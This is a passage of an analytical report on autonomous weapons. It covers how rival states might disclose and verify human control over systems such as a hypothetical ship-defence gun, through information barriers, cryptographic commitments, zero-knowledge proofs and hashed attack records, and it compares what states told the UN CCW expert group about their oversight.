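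B will notice that A has left the mode in use blank, the line B would most like to read when tensions are high. B might also question the promise about crewed aircraft, because it depends on the software telling a crewed aircraft from a drone. A form for the *Vincennes* could have truthfully stated that an officer approved every shot. The lines on training and civilian air traffic would have been more relevant to its shooting down of an airliner, and they are among the lines that reveal the least about capability.

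The approval process might look weaker on a real American form. The directive would exempt Palisade from review by a panel of senior officials because it defends a crewed ship against sudden attack, shoots only at objects and has a supervising operator. Ordinary procurement rules and a legal review would still apply. A form that included these details would be more useful to B than one that quoted the general policy.

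### Does secrecy leave only platitudes?

Officials who decide what to release may be blamed if a disclosure helps an enemy, but they get no credit if it prevents a battle. A careful official will therefore cut any line that seems specific, even though the specific lines are the ones that could persuade B. This caution is reasonable because B might combine harmless facts into something damaging, and the official can't know what else B has collected. After enough cuts, only a promise of responsible human control may be left, which any state could make whether or not it was true.

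The standard American formula seems to support this view. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security, the phrase has no agreed definition, and the United States told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Israel's experience shows that such assurances can achieve little. Israel has denied using AI to select targets in Gaza without human involvement but has said little about how its systems work. Marijan reports that this response did not satisfy people alarmed by press accounts of the systems. She expects military AI to remain highly classified and thinks outside evaluation is unlikely.

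The American phrase is vague because its drafters wanted room for different weapons and situations, not because of classification. The same public document gives details that outsiders can use, including its exemptions and the waiver. The government had to disclose that the senior review existed before Human Rights Watch could point out that no weapon had gone through it.

Most lines on the Palisade form are also specific enough that B could discover if they were false. If a destroyer shot down an unarmed drone 50 kilometres away, or if nobody answered at the duty desk, B would know the form was wrong. A careless state would have to think harder before sending it, so the form should persuade B a little more than a bare declaration would. Even if that gain were small, the form would also give captains and pilots the telephone number.

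Not all secrecy protects something valuable. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a trial of AI for managing classified information. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that, according to the memo behind the trial, outdated classification and declassification procedures had caused "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission. Faster procedures would make it quicker to go through a form line by line, though officials could use the time saved to share more with allies and nothing with China. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* accepts that sensitive operational information will always need protection but calls for governments to be significantly more open about military AI.

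The objection is much stronger for the upper half of the ladder. A can name the approving office and share the duty desk's number without much worry, but it has good reason to hide how Palisade responds to a fault. Marijan proposes "translucency" as a realistic aim for the uses of AI that matter most to global security. Applied to Palisade, B would know who can let the system fire by itself and which targets it may attack, but not whether it is set to fire by itself today.

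## How could a rival check a disclosure without seeing the system?

Suppose B's engineers read the software of Palisade, A's hypothetical ship-defence system, and find that in approval mode it cannot fire without an officer's command. A's technicians could load a different version that night. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the software update problem. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann points out that the same armed drone can attack under remote control or by itself, depending only on its software. He considers it practically impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

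The officer is even harder to inspect than the software. B's engineers may watch a careful officer study the screen and decline to fire, but they will learn little about how a tired officer would act on a night watch, after the machine has been right two hundred times in a row. No instrument measures judgement, so B can at best check things that usually go with it, such as how long officers take to decide and how often they refuse.

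### A box with two lights

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the 1990s. The United States and Russia wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, to confirm that plutonium from their surplus weapons was not reused in new ones. But an inspector who measured the plutonium in the usual way might learn how to design a warhead. In 1996 the three parties began the Trilateral Initiative to solve this problem. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the experts looked for a measurement that could not reveal anything classified and found none. They decided to take the sensitive measurements and hide them behind an "information barrier".

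The owner places the plutonium, in its container, inside a closed box. One detector records gamma rays, which show whether plutonium is present and whether it is weapons-grade (at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240). Another detector counts neutrons, which helps a computer calculate the plutonium's mass. The computer compares the results with unclassified limits the parties agreed in advance. The inspectors see only a green or red light for each of three tests: whether plutonium is present, whether it is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than the agreed minimum. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), the prototype could also disable itself if anyone opened it.

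The limits have to stay fixed, because inspectors who could change the minimum mass could find the true mass by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Ten answers would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size.

Three green lights prove that the box contains at least the agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. They don't prove that the plutonium came from a warhead. The experts had considered trying to establish that but thought it too risky for security. The lights also don't show how many warheads the owner has elsewhere.

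The lights are also useless if someone has rigged the box. The owner could build it to always show green, but might fear a hidden recorder if the IAEA built it instead. Mayhew reports that the parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together. In one workable arrangement, the states would make several copies so that the IAEA could take one away for examination and seal the rest.

In 2002 the experts reported that they had found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. But by then the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in the project, and a separate agreement on plutonium had drawn attention away. The Americans had also preferred to submit whole warhead cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs down first. The governments declared the study complete and never used the system. American and Russian laboratories kept working on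 the box, and as late as 2010 they demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. Mayhew concludes that scientists should develop such methods even when governments aren't interested, because political interest may not last long enough for scientists to start from nothing.

It would be difficult to build a box like this for Palisade. Nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent.

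The nearest equivalent is probably an inspection of the weapon's wiring. Harack and colleagues suggest that a neutral inspector could examine the hardware and confirm that the AI cannot reach the firing circuit, but they doubt that states would expose a weapon's design in this way. A could also bypass the restriction by having a computer ashore send the officer's code automatically.

### Committing to a record

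On the Palisade form, A left the entry for the current mode blank. With a cryptographic commitment, A could keep the mode secret now and later prove what it had written down.

The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, often of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code, or to make a second file that matches it. Each day A writes an entry *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and sends B the code

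*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*).

A year later, A gives *r* and *m* to an agreed examiner, who recomputes the code and compares it with the one B received. If A left out the random number, B could compute the codes for "approval mode" and "supervised mode" on the first day and see which one matched.

A matching code proves that A had written the entry by the day it sent the code and has not changed it since, but not that the entry was true to begin with. Unless the rules allow just one code per ship per day, A could also commit to two contradictory entries and later open only the convenient one, and it can always refuse to open any entry at all.

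*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applies the idea to North Korea. Its diplomats could bring a code to the negotiations, short enough to fit on a piece of paper, that committed them to a complete description of their nuclear and missile programmes. They would then reveal the sites in stages while inspectors visited them. This would give the United States the full declaration it wanted without giving it a list of targets. Each successful inspection would make the rest of the declaration more believable, because North Korea could not alter the parts it had not yet revealed.

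An examiner could also check A's daily log by opening *k* entries at random. If a share *f* of a long log is false, and the examiner can recognise a false entry, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

Opening twenty log entries gives a rival an 88% chance of finding at least one false entry if 10% of the log is false, but only an 18% chance if 1% is. Reaching 95% when 1% is false takes about 300 entries. The Trilateral Initiative's experts planned their samples around the 1% figure because they thought that diverting about that share of the stock could be strategically important.

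The hard part is recognising a false entry. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use commitments to declare where their conventional forces were in Europe. An inspector could have compared an opened entry with the tanks at the declared location, as under the Stockholm rules. B would rarely have comparable evidence for checking an entry about Palisade's mode.

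### Proving a statement without the data

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In a well-known illustration, one of A's officers holds a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind officer from B suspects that they are identical. B's officer hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A's officer then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, A's officer could only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, B's officer is almost certain that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

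Cryptographers can do something similar with computer programs. A could commit cryptographically to Palisade's software and prove to B, without revealing the software, that it holds fire when given a particular radar picture. But the proof applies only to the file A committed to, and A could install a different one on the ship. The proof also doesn't show how the software would respond to any other radar picture.

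The statement must also be precise enough to express mathematically. "The program sends no firing signal without a valid code" might qualify, but "the officer thought about it" would not. Harack and colleagues recommend further research on zero-knowledge proofs for AI and think major advances could greatly expand what states can verify.

### Recording each shot

Altmann would check after the fact whether a person controlled each attack, without inspecting the software. He first proposed the method with Mark Gubrud in 2013, as part of a treaty against autonomous weapons.

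1. At the control station, a "black box" records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and who was responsible. Another black box on the weapon records the shot.
2. Each side of the link computes a hash code of its record and stores it, with the time, in a separate "glass box".
3. The station sends its code to the weapon straight away. If the weapon's glass box holds that code, the two were in contact at the time of the attack.
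4. An international body collects the codes, but the state keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the body asks for some of them and checks that they match the codes.

The body could choose which attacks to check at random or because something looked suspicious, such as reactions too fast for a human or a swarm too large for its supposed operators to control. Altmann says that armed forces already routinely record remote attacks and that the extra cost would be negligible.

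A match proves that A has not edited the recording since the code was made, but not that the scene was genuine or that A recorded every attack. If a weapon fired without making a record, B would need other evidence of the shot to know that a record was missing. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study ways of cheating systematically.

These records offer the best evidence of whether operators use their judgement. An officer who approved 400 shots in a row, each within two seconds, probably wasn't assessing the targets. But records of refusals would also show B how often Palisade picks the wrong target, which is information about performance. Harack and colleagues would therefore like a computer to assess the records without any foreign official seeing them. They expect this to be extremely difficult, partly because legal rules are hard to turn into code.

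### Watching a test

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), describes how a state could back up a promise without a treaty or a partner. A state that had promised to limit its deployed missiles would commit to a declaration about its silos. A public random number generator would pick some of the silos for it to open, and anyone with satellite images could see whether they were empty.

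A could do much the same with its drone vessels. A public random number would determine which vessel to test, A would cut its radio link, and B would watch to see whether the vessel stopped. Because A could not choose the vessel, it could cheat reliably only by preparing the whole fleet for the test.

The test would prove that one vessel stopped on one day, but software can behave differently when it detects a test. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. A would find it harder to cheat in this way if B could choose the time and place at short notice. But neither side would want to test how the vessels behave in wartime.

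### Is it the system in service?

None of these methods shows that the weapon at sea matches the item B checked. CSET has suggested hashing the software during an inspection so that inspectors can return later and check whether the hash has changed. This works only if the weapon accurately reports what it is running, and a dishonest owner could make it report the old code.

Harack and colleagues describe a more secure procedure. Technicians would load the approved AI model onto the weapon in a facility that both sides have checked. The weapon would encrypt the model with a key unique to that piece of hardware. Inspectors could later test the encrypted model's fingerprint, perhaps even on wreckage, without being able to read the model. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware or facility that could do this, and they optimistically estimate that developing it would take several years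 of focused effort. Every legitimate update would presumably require another visit to the facility.

Most recent research on checking AI agreements concerns data centres, where the prospects are much better. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have shown how organisations can inspect code together and run it on each other's private data. They used a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data secret even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

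*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI use. It concludes that only those that depend on people, such as interviews and whistleblower protection, are available with little preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also concludes that most methods need years of research, but adds that physical access can often replace missing technology.

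| Method | How ready it is | Difficulty with a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable soon, but reliability is uncertain (Baker and colleagues) | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Confidential computing | Usable now for commercial AI (Harack) | A great power might break it |
| Monitoring devices attached to AI chips | Months of focused work (Harack and colleagues), or blocked by unsolved problems (Baker and colleagues) | The devices suit data centres, not a ship's computer |
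| Commitments checked in a neutral data centre | A few years (Harack) | The weapon must record honestly |
| Hashed records of attacks | Mostly existing technology (Altmann) | Examiners may learn military secrets |
| Proof of which model a weapon carries | Several years at best (Harack and colleagues) | The hardware does not exist |

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and expect it to be only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They think states could verify rules for data centres within the same period. Physical access is little help in verifying rules on weapons, because armed forces refuse to grant it.

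Small systems may also be harder to check, and Palisade's computer would fit in a cabinet below deck. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and note that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten found in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 leading chips, but may miss smaller ones.

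### When an unchecked disclosure is worth having

States have often agreed to arms control rules without verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40% of the regulated weapons had no oversight. Governments evidently thought unverified rules were worth agreeing to, though the finding doesn't show that they kept their promises, and the centre presents it as a warning to optimists about AI governance. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) write that non-binding agreements, and even tacit cooperation, have succeeded many times.

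An unchecked disclosure can be enough when wrongly believing it would do B little harm. Suppose a drone vessel is still far away, and B's captain is deciding whether to ring A's duty desk before shooting. If waiting by mistake would do a quarter of the harm of shooting by mistake, the captain should wait whenever the chance that A's account is true exceeds 0.2. Even the easily made declaration in the earlier example, which left B's belief at 0.54, is enough here. It would not be enough for a captain with a missile seconds away, or for a government deciding whether to drop its own approval step. B should use unverified information to add a pause or a telephone call, and keep its other defences as they are.

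A can also make an unchecked disclosure easier to check later. Altmann suggests using the records he proposes as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. A could start without B's agreement and without showing anyone a recording. If one of A's vessels later fired on a frigate, A could open that day's record, and refusing to do so would give B some reason to doubt A's account. But A would have to send the intermediary codes routinely, including on days when nothing happened, because a code first sent after the shooting would prove very little.

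## What have states told the UN expert group about their oversight of autonomous weapons?

Governments have been making unverified disclosures about the oversight of autonomous weapons for years, mostly in Geneva. They began discussing these weapons there in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2017 they have met as a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. Every CCW member can attend, and the group decides by consensus.

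A government can submit a working paper to the expert group, make a statement at a meeting, or say nothing. No rule requires it to describe its own forces, and no one checks the descriptions it offers. The UN publishes the papers.

### The principles of 2019 and the commentaries of 2020

In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. Ten came from a list it had finished the year before. The new one concerned the interaction between people and machines, according to Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group.

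Several of the principles concern oversight. People must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Armed forces should operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, consider how to protect it from hackers and terrorists, and assess its risks from design to deployment. But none requires a state to report how it does this.

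The Covid-19 pandemic led to an unusually full round of disclosure. In 2020 the group's chair, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, did not know when delegates would meet again, so he invited states to explain in writing how they applied the principles at home. In *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Bruun counts 23 papers from 26 states, civil society groups and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries. Russia wanted the group to wait until everyone could meet in person and stayed away from the September session, but it did send a commentary. This appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by disarmament campaigners.

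### Seven states and five kinds of detail

The table below compares seven states, all of which sent commentaries in 2020. It includes the United States and China as the two rivals most often discussed in connection with military AI, and Russia as the other great military power. Australia, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Israel have advanced armed forces and have spoken or written in Geneva about how people supervise weapons. The seven are not a random sample, since four are close American partners and major drone makers such as Turkey are missing. The selection also favors states that describe their procedures, so the average submission is probably less detailed than the table suggests.

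Disclosures differ in how much they reveal. A policy is a general rule, such as keeping people responsible. A procedure sets out who does what and when. A design feature is something engineers build into the weapon, such as an off switch. Test results and accident reports reveal the most because they show whether these measures work.

The table draws on the states' own papers and statements and the American directive. For Australia, Britain and Russia, it also relies on other people's accounts, which may leave out details. "Empty" means none of this material mentions such a disclosure, though the state may have made one elsewhere.

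| State | Policy | Procedure | Design feature | Test result | Accident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels" of human judgment | Senior review, legal review, certification of operators | Status displays, ways to switch functions off, protection against tampering | Empty | Empty |
| Australia | People control a weapon throughout its life | Nine stages, from government strategy to evaluation after use | Empty | Empty | Empty |
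| United Kingdom | People and machines interact throughout a weapon's life | The human role at different stages, in general terms | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Netherlands | A person decides to deploy the weapon | Legal review | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Israel | Human judgment at every stage | People test, review and approve a weapon, and may limit its area and time | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Russia | The person planning an operation decides on use | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
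| China | Acceptable weapons are always under human control | Advice to all countries: training and tiered regulation | Advice to all countries: a way to suspend the weapon | Empty | Empty |

Twenty of the 35 cells are empty, including every cell for test results and accident reports. Five states disclosed no design feature, and Russia disclosed no procedure. China's cells for procedure and design would also be empty if the table counted only what a state says about its own forces.

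The cells are empty partly because diplomats in Geneva mostly argue about law, and nobody has asked them to provide accident records. The Pentagon, for example, published a censored report on the *Vincennes* at home.

### The American directive

The United States has disclosed the most, largely because it had already published its main rules at home. Its papers refer other governments to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and replaced with a new version in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, including weapons that an operator can override.

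Both editions require senior officials to approve a non-exempt weapon twice. In 2012 these officials were the under secretaries of defence for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The 2023 edition replaces the chairman with the vice chairman and, in the first review, replaces the under secretary for acquisition with the under secretary for research and engineering. A foreign planner can therefore identify the officials who would have to approve such a weapon.

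The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) has one enclosure on testing and another on what the senior reviewers should examine. It also prohibits semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from picking new targets by themselves when they lose contact. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that attacks only targets an operator has selected.

The exemptions have grown since then. In addition to the older one for defending crewed ships, the new edition has one for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and robotic vehicles against objects, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). If A's patrol vessel were American, it would not need approval from the three senior officials to carry a gun that shoots down approaching drones.

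The United States recommended further practices in its commentary for the expert group, *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). It said authorities should certify that operators have had the right training. Screens should be easy for a trained operator to understand, show what the system is doing, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Lawyers should review a weapon again after a modification, or when commanders want to use it in a significantly different way. Armed forces should have procedures for reporting and investigating incidents that may have broken the law.

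The commentary also addresses who chooses the target, describing three uses of autonomy. In the first, the weapon homes in on a target the operator has picked. In the second, software helps the operator decide what to attack. In the third, the weapon attacks targets that the operator did not know about when switching it on. The United States considers the third use lawful under certain conditions, and gives the example of a system that shoots down incoming projectiles. So it has told its rivals openly that it does not promise human approval of every shot.

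### The allies and Russia

Australia's 2019 paper describes a "system of control" with nine stages. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, uses a rifle to explain the idea. Before a soldier fires it, a government has decided to buy it, testers have checked that it works, lawyers have confirmed that its use can be lawful, instructors have trained the soldier, and commanders have set rules for shooting. Australia argues that people can control an autonomous weapon in the same way, through many decisions over the weapon's life. On this view, a weapon could lawfully carry out a lethal strike with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

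Sanders, a former Australian army legal officer, finds Australia's account useful but incomplete because it describes the stages without setting the standard a weapon must meet at each one. Readers learn that the weapon is tested, but not how often it may mistake a lorry for a tank and still pass. Sanders points out that the system mostly describes what a modern military already does. This makes the paper easy to believe but limits what a rival can infer from it, because a careless army could describe the same stages. She also worries that when many people share control, each may assume that someone else is responsible for legal compliance.

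Israel's account is similar but shorter. In *Human Element in the use of lethal force*, a statement for the Israeli foreign ministry, Segev (2019) promised that humans would always be in charge of developing and acquiring these weapons, including their programming, testing, legal review and approval. Segev added that the person who decides to use one should restrict it to an area or a period "if deemed necessary" to comply with the law. Five years later, in its contribution to a UN report, Israel stressed that international law does not require "human control". The two statements are compatible, but a rival that read only the first might think Israel had accepted a stricter duty than it has.

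British officials oppose new law on autonomous weapons but have still written about the human role in their use. In *UK policy on autonomous weapons*, a study for Article 36, Moyes (2020) finds useful detail on human control scattered through British statements, though he thinks the government's political position hides it. In November 2020 Britain submitted an expert paper on the human role in autonomous warfare. The UK Ministry of Defence (2021) then told campaigners that states should exchange good practice for each stage of a weapon's life, from development to use. The Netherlands concentrated on legal review, and in 2017 it submitted a joint paper with Switzerland on how states review new weapons.

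Russia has said the least about how it supervises these weapons. Russia (2018), a paper mostly about definitions, praised the CCW for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate defence interests. A 2019 paper, as summarised in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, argues that existing law limits these weapons sufficiently and that the person who plans a military operation decides whether and how to use them. The second point is true of almost any armed force.

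The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) covers every written submission from 2013 to 2023 and finds that what participants said about legal reviews developed little over that time. But at a 2023 meeting in Sydney, state representatives, academics and people from industry turned the submissions into a list of 30 elements of possible good practice.

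### China's narrow category

China's position has changed several times. In December 2016 it supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, like the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. Its April 2018 paper dropped that support, as Lawfare, an American site on national security law, noted. Days later, however, the Chinese delegation called for a ban. According to Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, China told campaigners that the ban would cover only the use of such weapons, not their development or production. Lawfare saw "strategic ambiguity" in China's position.

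The 2018 paper gave a lethal autonomous weapon five features, which the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes in full:

1. It carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it after it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
5. It learns by itself and can develop beyond what people expected.

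China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the same five features to define an "unacceptable" weapon, and proposes that states consider a treaty to prohibit weapons with all five. Lethality is one of the five, and a lethal weapon could have any of 16 combinations of the other four, of which the ban would cover only one. Fitting a weapon with an off switch would exempt it. No sensible commander would want a weapon with all five features, since it would kill regardless of target and could not be stopped, making it as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy.

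China describes "acceptable" weapons as those that are always under human control, that people can suspend at any time, and that comply with the laws of war. Many real weapons would be neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" under China's descriptions. Suppose B sends out an uncrewed submarine that hunts A's warships for a week without radio contact. It isn't unacceptable, because it attacks only warships and cannot learn, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China's paper gives no rule for this submarine, although A would surely want to know about it more than about a machine that kills indiscriminately.

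A definition like this is part of the disclosure, because a promise covers only the weapons that fit the definition. The United States can infer from it which weapons China might agree to forgo and, from what it leaves out, how many China wants to remain free to build. China's stated reason is that general prohibitions or restrictions might undermine countries' legitimate defence.

Other governments have done the same. Russia's definition left out ammunition and anything in which an operator takes part. The Dutch government's 2017 definition covered only weapons whose attack nobody could stop after launch. That year, British military doctrine reserved "autonomous" for machines able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no machine could then do. Britain also repeatedly said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, a promise its definition made easy to keep.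 A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) recommended that the group identify the weapons' characteristics instead of negotiating a definition.

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a CCW review conference. The paper urged all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent in using military AI and to keep their weapons under human control, according to the state newspaper China Daily. China's 2022 paper goes slightly further, calling for necessary human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life and "comprehensive and systematic" training for the people who develop and use it.

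### What the two rivals could learn about each other

Suppose an American planner reads everything China has submitted, and a Chinese planner reads the American papers and the directive those papers cite. Each has a list of questions.

| Question | What the Chinese planner could learn | What the American planner could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a new weapon? | Three named officials, twice, with exemptions and a waiver | Nothing |
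| When do lawyers look at it again? | After a modification or a significant new use | Nothing |
| Who may operate it? | People certified as trained | People with systematic training |
| Can a person stop it? | Operators should have clear procedures for switching functions off | Yes, "at any time", if the weapon is "acceptable" |
| Must a person pick each target? | No | Unclear, because "human control" has no definition |
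| What if it loses contact? | A semi-autonomous weapon must not choose new targets | Nothing |
| Has the process ever stopped a weapon? | By 2019 no weapon had been required to go through senior review | Nothing |

An American planner can learn little about China's oversight from its papers, mainly because China writes about what countries should do. The 2022 paper never mentions an office, a regulation or a weapon belonging to the Chinese armed forces. When China (2025) described its own record to CCW members, it again listed principles and earlier position papers. These documents contain so few claims about China's oversight that nobody could use them to show that Beijing had lied about it.

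China's 2022 paper does not mention legal reviews of new weapons, though China is required to conduct them as a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (Article 36). The United States has not joined the treaty and denies that Article 36 binds it as customary law, but it has described its own reviews at some length.

The Chinese planner also has better reason to believe the directive than a paper written for Geneva. The Pentagon wrote the directive to instruct its own engineers, testers and commanders, so a false version would mislead them too. A Geneva paper has no such second audience. Yoder and Spaniel make a similar argument, that a false public account is hard to maintain. American journalists and campaigners can also ask the Pentagon awkward questions about the directive. The Pentagon made its 2019 statement about the unused senior review to the trade publication Breaking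 Defense (2023), which raised the possibility that officials had waived the review.

Still, the Chinese planner would lack most of the information that matters in a crisis. The directive does not show which weapons have received waivers, what the testers found, or which mode a ship's defences are currently in. The Pentagon can also change the rules at any time.

Some of what American planners don't know about Chinese oversight may also be due to how China publishes information. They could look for Chinese military regulations, job advertisements or articles by officers, and might learn more from these than from China's papers for the expert group. But China has published no known equivalent of the US directive on autonomous weapons, so those few papers make up an unusually large part of its official record.

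### Why some states disclosed more than others

The columns for test results and accidents are empty because states keep that information secret. Article 36 (2016) observed that states do not have to share their legal reviews, because governments see secrecy as important for keeping a military advantage, but that they may describe how they carry them out. Governments have mostly described their procedures and withheld the reviews. The American commentary recommends that states share good practices, and even reviews of particular weapons "where appropriate", while bearing in mind national security and companies' commercial secrets, which leaves states free to share nothing.

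Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the missing procedures. Australia named nine stages without apparent harm, and the United States has had its approval rules on a public website for years. China does not cite secrecy in its papers. It says that countries should decide on measures according to their national situation, and that the group has to settle the definition of these weapons before it can negotiate practical controls. There may also be an unstated reason, since a state that considers itself the weaker side has more to lose from openness.

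The United States was open partly because it wanted to show that no new treaty was needed. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in *Keynote Address to Israel Defense Forces' Third International Conference* (2019) that the United States had used its working papers to explain how the existing law of war applied to autonomy. He contrasted this with other delegations' calls for a ban or a new principle of human control, which he thought rested on mistaken premises. A government arguing that existing law and careful procedures are enough will choose disclosures that make its procedures look good.

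Campaigners distrust these disclosures. France and Germany presented the eleven principles as a political declaration, and Article 36 complained in 2019 that this would let the two countries claim to have acted. Article 36 (2015) had already told the CCW that states' legal reviews were too weak to settle the questions these weapons raised. Describing a weak review in a UN paper does not strengthen it, and may make a binding rule seem less urgent.

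States' positions on a treaty give the campaigners some support. Bruun lists Australia, Israel, Britain and the United States among the states that called a binding instrument counterproductive in 2020, and all four have described their procedures. But Russia also opposed new law and disclosed almost nothing, so opposition to a treaty does not by itself lead a state to disclose. Disclosure has also helped critics, since Sanders could show what Australia's nine stages lacked only because Australia had published them. A future treaty that required national controls would need states to describe them in much the same way.

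Some governments have asked for more disclosure. Argentina's *Questionnaire on the Legal Review Mechanisms of New Weapons* (2019) invited other states to explain how they conduct reviews, and in 2020 Chile and Switzerland complained that national processes lacked transparency. China's 2022 paper supports exchanges between countries through case studies, scenario workshops and the sharing of practices, so an American official could reasonably ask China for a case study of its own.

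## What have governments agreed about exchanging such information?

The expert group has also discussed what governments should tell one another about these weapons, but has written very little about it. In 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft, known as the rolling text, which he revised as governments commented on it. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), mentions exchange between states once, in the second half of a paragraph on legal reviews of new weapons.

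| Wording | What it means for A |
|---|---|
| "In this context" | The sentence covers legal reviews, not testing, shutdown or accidents |
| "voluntary" | A can decline without giving a reason |
| "exchange" | A can wait for B to go first, because there is no form, deadline or meeting place |
| "relevant practices" | A would describe how its lawyers work, not what they concluded about a particular vessel |
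| "between States" | A could talk only to its allies and never to B |
| "is encouraged" | A has no duty to do anything |
| "bearing in mind national security considerations" | A decides for itself what is too sensitive |
| "or commercial restrictions on proprietary information" | A can withhold something harmless to its security because a manufacturer objects |

This reaches the third of nine rungs on the ladder of disclosures, which runs from published policy to live software. The United States had already gone that far in its 2020 commentary. China's 2022 paper does not mention legal reviews, and China could disclose nothing more and still act consistently with the sentence.

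The wording also dates back to 2019, when the group's report said that exchanging "best practices" on legal reviews could be beneficial, with the same two reservations about security and commerce. Over six years of talks, the group replaced "could be beneficial" with "is encouraged" and dropped the word "best". Dropping "best" may be a small improvement, since B wants to know what A does, and A can describe a practice without recommending it to everyone.

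The draft is firmer about accidents, but it leaves each state to handle its own. States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war, so A's investigators would report to A. The requirement might also miss the kind of incident that most worries the captain of B's frigate. If A's drone vessel ignored a stop command and nearly rammed the frigate in peacetime, it might break no law of war.

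The group's December draft did not adopt an existing model for compulsory disclosure. The draft would have let states keep a few prohibited autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch took this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which requires states that keep such munitions to report how many they hold and what they use them for. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that one participant at an online consultation in January 2026 pointed out that the draft had borrowed the exception but left out the reporting. Others objected that legal reviews, testing and training were only recommendations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the group in March that this part of the text should become the basis for legal rules.

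### The report of September 2026

The group held its last session under that mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcripts, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Brazil spoke on the first day for 39 parties to the convention and called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, and the African Group agreed. These states mainly wanted to stop others from cutting the draft.

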